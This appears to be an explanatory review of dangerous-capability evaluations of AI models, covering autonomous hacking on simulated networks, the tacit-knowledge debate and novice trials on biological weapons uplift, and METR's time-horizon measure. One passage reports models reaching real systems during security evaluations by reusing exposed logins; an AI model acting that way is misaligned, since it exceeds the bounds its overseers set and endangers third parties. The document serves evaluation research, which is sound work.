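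A trial in which almost everyone fails is also poor at detecting uplift. Suppose that 78 people in each group attempt a challenge and AI triples the chance of success from 1% to 3%. On average, about one person would succeed without AI and two with it, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck. The finding of "no significant uplift" on the harder attacks was therefore compatible with a real benefit. It was even weaker evidence about what the models could do on their own, a question that RAND later answered at very low cost.

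The retest's cost and speed figures call for some caution because at least one run did not start from a clean target. The AI model in that run used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that are only partly repaired after an attack.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

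A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step range called The Last Ones. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

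Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's retest, came next with an average of 16 steps. So in that month, Opus 4.6 could beat every one of RAND's challenges but completed only half of the steps in a longer attack on average.

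Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether it could have attacked the industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, though the first successes on Cooling Tower are harder to explain that way.

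OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute considers hacking ability to be increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is unable to hack just because its developer never trained it to.

The institute responded with a range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The staff followed many standard defensive practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the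 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds, but not that it always does. A model that succeeds on 78% of runs would get twelve in a row about one time in 20.

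The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterwards, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute had already raised its forecasts several times that year. Some news coverage compared the five months it took to build and secure the range with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run of 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9 points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks, so the comparison does not show how long human attackers would need.

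A newer model explains most of the surprise here. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range that both Astra models beat, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A human sense of difficulty may also have contributed to the surprise, because the designers relied on practices that defenders developed against human attackers. But the models' quick improvement could still have surprised people who judged the range's difficulty correctly.

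A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. Their successes are therefore not evidence that a model can break in from outside. The result still has some value, and the mistake has little effect on the comparison with earlier ranges, because AISI's ranges normally begin once the attacker has access to the network. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

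Errors in a test set-up can hide ability, as missing tools did in Meta's test, or help the models, as the error in Zero Energy did. Evaluators tend to think of the first kind. Both kinds are easiest to overlook when the result agrees with what the evaluator already believes, so an unexpected success deserves the same inspection as an unexpected failure.

### Whether the tests overstate real ability

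The designer of a capture-the-flag task guarantees that a solution exists and that the solver will know when it has found it. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that AI models solved nine of ten challenges, but notes that a clear definition of success pushes agents to continue after partial progress. In real security work, progress is gradual and the agent may not know whether it has finished. Glazunov and Brand similarly cautioned that their own results came from isolated challenges, which leave out the search for the right place to look in a large system, though this makes up much of security research. They thought in 2024 that the tools needed to improve substantially before they could matter to researchers' daily work.

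Zero Energy partly answers this objection, because nobody had planted a route. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. But the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. This made it easier to search, though it also gave the models fewer ways in.

The most important thing these tests leave out is an opponent. The Last Ones had no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but nobody watched the network or responded. Suppose that each of 32 steps carries a 5% chance that a defender notices and stops the attack. A model that performs every step perfectly would finish 19% of the time (0.95^32). An equally capable model with a 1% chance of being noticed per step would finish 72%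 of the time. Evaluators can't tell these two models apart on a range without defenders.

Defenders would also reduce the benefit of repeated attempts, which contributed to the gains on InterCode-CTF and CyberSecEval 2. In a test, the model can try again on an unchanged target, but a company that notices a failed attack can fix the weakness. An attacker who does not care which company to rob can instead try each one once. If the model succeeds against 5% of companies, an attacker who tries 100 of them can expect five successes, even if no company allows a second attempt.

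Sperisen and colleagues conclude that evaluations need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Tests of attack alone also leave out how AI helps defenders. The institute had reached a similar view after testing Mythos Preview, and planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

Reports of real attacks give a rough check on the tests. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview's first success, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This fits the view that the tests overstate the danger, although attackers also need time to adopt new tools, and Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview. As evidence against that view, the article also reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta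 reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used freely available hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency said the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost.

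A test without defenders is therefore probably a reasonable guide to what a model can do against organisations that neglect basic security, but a poor guide to what it can do against well-defended ones. The Zero Energy results also overstate what the public versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can do, because the institute tested both models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. They may understate what the underlying models can do, since the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

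Adding defenders would make the tests more realistic but harder to interpret. Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that beats tired or inexperienced staff might fail against a better team, so evaluators would have to describe the defenders as carefully as the model's tools and token budget.

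## Biology and the assumption of tacit knowledge

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but somebody who wanted to make a biological weapon would have to do physical work in a laboratory. Many people assessing the danger have found this reassuring because they assume that laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained by practice that is thought hard to put into words. A baker may know by touch when dough is ready without being able to explain how, and an apprentice learns this by working alongside the baker. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the same is true of biology, where delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and people learn them from mentors. If so, a language model trained on text can add little to a novice's ability to cause harm.

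This conclusion holds only if the harmful work requires practised skill, text cannot convey that skill, and the novice has no other way to get it. Critics have disputed each of these premises. For example, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence against them.

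Some version of the assumption appears in much of the early work on AI and biological risk. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 study of GPT-4 that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence, quoted this and added that the need for specialist training and well-equipped laboratories remains a formidable barrier. A US government commission on biotechnology was also reassuring in January 2024, but for a different reason. It thought language models offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet.

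### The argument that the assumption is wrong

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may have created a false sense of security. RAND published the final version on 31 December 2025. In the June 2025 preprint, they argue that assessors wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and that their tests overlook how AI could help people both with and without relevant skills.

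Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal chemistry training. They also review past efforts to document how to construct dangerous viruses, which they think show that text can convey how to do such work. From these cases they list "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and performing technical procedures, that a language model can describe. They asked three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a procedure relevant to making such viruses, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user.

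The Norwegian case shows that one determined amateur could do difficult technical work, but not how many others tried and failed. It also concerns chemistry, and living material is more sensitive to handling than most chemicals. The conversations with the models show that accurate instructions can be written down, but the transcripts can't show whether a novice could follow them.

### The case for tacit knowledge

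In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people who dismiss tacit knowledge define it too narrowly, as laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet. Some tacit knowledge is unconscious, so an expert may perform an essential movement without knowing that it matters. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. A written procedure also has to be adapted to local equipment, supplies and even water.

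In the Soviet weapons programme, a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent samples and extensive written instructions to a production site in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years, and production took five years in all. This is a strong example of written instructions not being enough even for trained people, but the site was trying to produce the weapon on an industrial scale. A small group with a more modest aim might face fewer of these problems.

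Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a novice can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong. This objection would hold even if every skill could be put into words, but it gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes.

Peppin and colleagues relied more on experiments. They found four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One tested small groups of students but had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study had 45 participants, and OpenAI's had 100, half of whom had doctorates in biology. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but gave too few details for others to judge it. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk, and recommended studying the whole series of steps an attack requires.

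These studies could not settle the dispute because they were small, used models that are now old, and only had participants gather information and write plans. Neither side had results from a large experiment in which novices did the physical work in dispute.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

If practical knowledge can't be written down, a model trained mostly on text should do badly when a virologist asks why an experiment went wrong. Jasper Götting and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct ones and no others.

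Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did better than 94% of the experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

The surveyed specialists had not expected AI to match top virologists on this troubleshooting test until after 2030. The assumption of tacit knowledge probably contributed to that error. Experts learn to diagnose failed experiments by running many experiments, so they may assume that an AI with no hands-on experience can't diagnose them. But some respondents may not have known what o3 could do.

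The score still needs careful reading, because strict marking turns a modest advantage on each statement into a large advantage on whole questions. And o3 got more than half of the questions wrong, which matters a great deal if the person asking can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered mostly written questions, alternating between AI and only the internet. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer problems, and each had either AI or only the internet throughout. Those with AI could combine several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

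The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance means odds of 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a chance of about 18%. The paper's adjusted figures are about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI.

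On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, which was higher than the experts' score. The following table converts the scores into accuracy per statement, assuming that every question has five statements and that mistakes are independent. For example, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets all five right 22% of the time (0.74^5).

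| Who answered | Whole questions correct | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 55% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.1% | 74% |
| Novices with AI and the internet | 27.7% | 77% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% | 85% |

On these assumptions, novices without AI did barely better than random guessing, which would get 50% of statements and 3% of questions right. With AI, they did about as well as the experts. But the comparison with experts is rough, because the novices generally had more time and only ten of them did most of the written questions.

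Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and some may have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Testing a model through its users can therefore understate its ability, just as testing it without the right tools can. RAND removed this limit from its hacking challenges by letting an agent do the work.

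Two exceptions show how much these results depend on the task. Novices with AI did better than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but a few participants had found the questions posted online. On a long virology problem, AI made no significant difference (53.4% with it and 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the participants had received the key scientific paper. If so, AI helped novices on other tasks partly by helping them find the right source.

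### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial whose results forecasters had tried to predict. Earlier physical studies had been rare, short or limited to about ten people. In this one, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

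The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. All the materials were harmless, but three core tasks together resembled work needed to make a virus.

Only five people without AI and four with it completed all three core tasks. The ratio between the groups was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI either cutting success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

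To decide how many people to recruit, the researchers had estimated success on each task. These estimates are useful because they record what the researchers expected AI to help with.

| Core task | Expected: internet / AI | Actual: internet / AI | Actual difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% / 58% | 55.3% / 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Choosing and combining materials | 58.5% / 85.5% | 18.4% / 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
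| Final core task | 42% / 63% | 11.8% / 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| All three | 18.8% / 40.4% | 6.6% / 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

The researchers expected AI to add only 5 points to success at growing cells, which takes sterile handling and a trained eye, but 27 points to success at choosing and combining materials, which involves much more work on paper. Instead, AI appeared to help most with growing cells and not at all with the materials. The gain in growing cells could still be due to chance, but the interval for the materials task rules out anything close to 27 points.

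More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells with no teacher, which counts against the assumption of tacit knowledge. This is stronger evidence than Hong and colleagues' statement that people found growing cells much easier than anticipated, because their own planning figure of 53% was almost exactly right. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Revill and Jefferson had argued that information technology was making tacit knowledge less of a barrier, and video is a plausible example, since it can show a movement that nobody can describe well. The novices may already have learned from the internet some of the skill that people expected AI to be unable to teach.

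Other outcomes mostly favoured AI. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. In the full sample, the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. AI users also had slightly higher success rates on a warm-up task in measuring liquids and on a final measurement task, though neither difference was significant. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

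A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. If the estimate were right, it would matter because small gains can build up over a chain of tasks. A gain of 1.4 times on each of three tasks would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7 (1.4³), if success on each were independent.

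The trial also made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The laboratory was fully equipped, the researchers had simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine the results into one continuous process. But the participants were neither especially motivated nor especially skilled at using AI. Two-fifths of those given AI access never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

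Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the models of 2025 had not been good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to find out which was right in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with RAND. They examined conversations and laboratory notebooks from the task in which AI had been expected to help most.

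Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The original count had therefore made it look as if most people planned correctly and then failed at the bench.

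| People with AI who requested materials | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Made a planning error | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

More than half of the 60 thus went wrong in a part of the task that they could have solved on a computer. The models often gave incorrect advice on that part, and the participants could not tell. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot check what a model tells them. It also undermines the idea that a lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. The original interpretation probably seemed convincing because people expected the physical work to be the hard part.

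Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. If all 60 participants had received a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of those with only the internet. This estimate is generous, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 of 29 people failed, so correct advice was often not enough.

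### How a high test score and a failed experiment fit together

People who can answer a virologist's questions can usually do a virologist's work too, because they learned the answers by doing the work. A novice using a model lacks that practice, even if the model has much of the knowledge, and also has to relay information to and from the model. Someone who judges a model as they would a person may overlook this and expect anyone who uses a model that outscores experts to work like an expert.

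Test questions hide much of that last problem because an expert writes them, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not notice the important detail, let alone mention it. Hong and colleagues think this may be one reason the benchmarks overstated how useful the models would be.

Laboratory work also requires many correct decisions, so a model's occasional errors add up, as they did when GPT-4 decoded ciphers letter by letter. A person who can recognise an error will fix it and continue, but a novice who tries again may spend weeks changing the wrong thing.

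People therefore underrated how much practical knowledge a model could learn from text and images, so the results of the Virology Capabilities Test surprised them. They then overrated what a novice could do with that knowledge, although the trial's forecasters and planners had also overrated novices working without AI.

Tacit knowledge still matters. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested models on planning and changing laboratory procedures. Models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse when the task required an expert's sense of which approach is best. Scientists notice a similar limit. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

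### What developers do with the results

Developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A biological threshold usually concerns how much a model would help someone make a weapon, which nobody can test directly. Developers therefore combine knowledge tests with trials in which novices write plans. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the notable uplift in these trials contributed to the decision to release the model under stricter protections. They also note that earlier trials of this kind had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

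Anthropic now distinguishes between existing chemical or biological weapons and novel ones. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers existing weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Trials with novices provide little evidence about the higher threshold, because a person designing a new weapon would probably already be an expert. Brent and McKelvey criticize existing tests for overlooking experts.

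The laboratory trial can't show that a model is below a threshold either. Suppose a developer promised stronger safeguards for any model that doubled a novice's success on a typical task. The pooled interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no effect and a doubling. A developer that had to rule out a doubling would need the safeguards, while one that waited for proof of a doubling would not. Several developers took the more cautious approach in 2025. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful, and warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

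Physical trials are also slow. The participants finished in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026 and the reanalysis followed in November, by which time the models were several generations old. A company with only weeks to decide whether to release a model has to rely mainly on written tests and choose how much to discount their results. The 2025 trial is a poor guide to that choice if newer models no longer give the bad advice that held the participants back.

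No trial of comparable size with 2026 models seems to have appeared. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous results that charts in scientific papers tend to leave out. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than exam questions are, but they don't involve handling samples.

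Automation could weaken the assumption even if text becomes no better at teaching practical skills. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. The person making the request needs less practical skill, but the work still depends on the skill of the people who built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The published demonstrations do not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

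A new trial could test the assumption more directly by adding a third group that receives written instructions checked by experts. If that group did much better than people using AI, bad advice would be the main limit, and better models could remove it. If it failed about as often, the limit would be the novices' manual skill or their ability to notice what had gone wrong. Recording each person's plan separately from the physical result would keep evaluators from attributing planning mistakes to poor lab technique, as the original count did.

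## Human working time as a scale of difficulty, and the alternatives

The planners of the laboratory trial had to guess how hard its core tasks were for people, and two of their three guesses were far off. For software tasks, METR mostly avoids guessing by paying skilled people to do each task and timing them. METR had earlier doubted whether human time was a good measure of difficulty for models, but in 2025 it based its best-known result on that measure.

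A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their graph became known well beyond specialists, and one group of forecasters, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

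A horizon of two hours expresses how hard tasks are by how long they take people. It does not mean that a model can work for two hours, although the name can suggest that. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Staff collect self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
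2. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models.
3. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in 30 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long, the square root of 30 × 120.
4. Staff choose an agent set-up for the model by trying it on a small separate group of tasks. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times.
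5. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated or ran short of tokens.
6. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, and reads off the human time at which it crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it has this form:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The number α sets how well the model does on one-minute tasks, and β sets how quickly its success falls each time the human time doubles. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

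Suppose the best fit for a model has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Its horizon is then 2^6, or 64 minutes.

| Human time | log₂(*t*) | α − β log₂(*t*) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −1.2 | 23% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 13 minutes and 99% at about 19 seconds. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The headline number therefore gives little guidance to somebody who wants to rely on a model without checking its work.

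### How well human time predicts success

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used only models' results to estimate how hard METR's tasks were for the models, then compared these estimates with the logarithm of human working time. A straight-line fit had an R² of 0.81, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on the line.

The wide range of task lengths inflates this figure. METR's original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, or almost 16 doublings, and nearly any measure of difficulty would separate a one-second task from a day's work. If the tasks cover that range evenly and the scatter is the same throughout, an R² of 0.81 for the whole set corresponds to only about 0.21 among tasks of one to 16 hours. Human time is therefore good for telling short tasks from long ones, but much less reliable for predicting which of two long tasks a model will fail.

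Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found a further weakness. They let the data determine how difficulty for models rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

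Tasks that take people equally long can also differ a lot in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across the whole data set. If human time determined a model's chance of success on each task and the runs were independent, all runs of a model on a task would agree in about 60% of cases, but they agreed in 83%. A 50% horizon therefore describes a group of tasks, and an evaluator cannot infer from it whether a model can do one particular dangerous task of that length.

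In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for or against the forecast, and Cotra did not take the exact number literally. The November figure is close to the original forecast of 24 hours, though it comes from different tasks.

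METR's set mixes security tasks with other software work. The Last Ones, a simulated attack built by the UK institute and estimated to take a person 20 hours, gives a rough figure for hacking alone. Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in nine of 20 attempts between them, which puts the 50% point for that attack near 20 hours. However, this figure rests on a single task whose human time is only an estimate. Mythos Preview also failed on the institute's industrial network, so a single time horizon for hacking would hide how much the model's success varies between targets.

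### Why the scale can work for software

Human difficulty is most useful for ordering variants of one kind of task, such as shorter and longer mazes. METR's tasks are more varied, but much software work consists of the same activities: reading code, changing it, running it and fixing what broke. A longer task usually means more of these steps for both a person and an agent. Few obstacles affect only people or only agents, because the instructions and results are mostly text, both can run programs, and neither has to handle physical objects.

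That similarity is missing in computer use. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday work in ordinary programs, where they must read the screen and operate the controls. Two annotators timed each task.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Ranking the groups by human time gave the right order, but almost half of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents. Agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer. Human time therefore predicted how much work a task involved better than whether the agent would succeed, since an agent can fail a two-minute task by misreading a button.

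In 2025, Toby Ord gave a precise form to the idea that longer tasks offer more chances to fail. He suggested that each additional minute a task takes a human adds the same risk of failure for a model, so that the model has a half-life *h* and succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*). A model with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. Later analyses found that success on long tasks falls more slowly than this formula predicts, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk per minute declines as a task goes on.

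*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a horizon curve can't establish this, because tasks also differ from one another. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the others. It would fail about 55% of four-hour tasks. On eight-hour tasks, it would fail in only about 21% of the runs that survive the first four hours. The risk appears to drop over time, although it is constant for each kind of task, because the surviving runs are mostly on the easier kind. Counting steps is thus a plausible explanation of why human time works as a measure of difficulty for software tasks, but the curve alone does not prove it.

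### Calculators and other exceptions

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 small multiplications, and multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000. At three seconds each, a person needs five minutes for the first problem and more than eight hours for the second. A suitable calculator gets both right every time. Its success rate does not fall as the time a person would need rises, so β is zero and the formula for the horizon is undefined. It would be misleading to say the calculator has an enormous horizon, because it cannot do a one-minute task of any other kind.

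A shallow slope can also inflate the horizon. If β in the worked example were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the horizon would rise from 64 minutes to 68 hours, with no change in the model's performance on one-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend checking that human time predicts success before interpreting a horizon. Human time predicts success on METR's software tasks overall, but it did not when METR tried to extend the method to tests of video understanding.

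METR also excludes some awkward cases by definition. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. It treats a search for a few facts in ten million words the same way. This is sensible for a measure of sustained work, but it leaves out much of what machines do best. An agent that searches ten million stolen messages for one password can cause serious harm, even if the search does not count as a long task.

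### Which tasks and which people

*How to game the METR plot* objected that too few tasks determined the result. The original set had only six tasks that take people two to four hours, most of them from security contests, so solving one more would raise a model's success rate in that range by 17 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none, and the post suggests this was because Anthropic was being careful about hacking ability. A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on security contests.

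METR has since expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, then added longer ones. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so doing well on one family raises a model's score less. Having more tasks reduces the effect of luck, but a company can still train its models on tasks that resemble the test.

How designers pick tasks can also distort the scale. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write tests for agents, starts from what is hard for a human expert. It warns that testing a task on models often shows that a task that seemed hard is easy, or the reverse. It also says a task is too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days. If designers then discard the long tasks that models can do, human time will look like a better predictor of failure than it is, and the estimated horizon will be too short.

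People typically made about four attempts at each of METR's 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead, so even this scale rests partly on guesses. These estimates were more common for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended leading universities. But they start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, and someone who already knew the project could be much faster.

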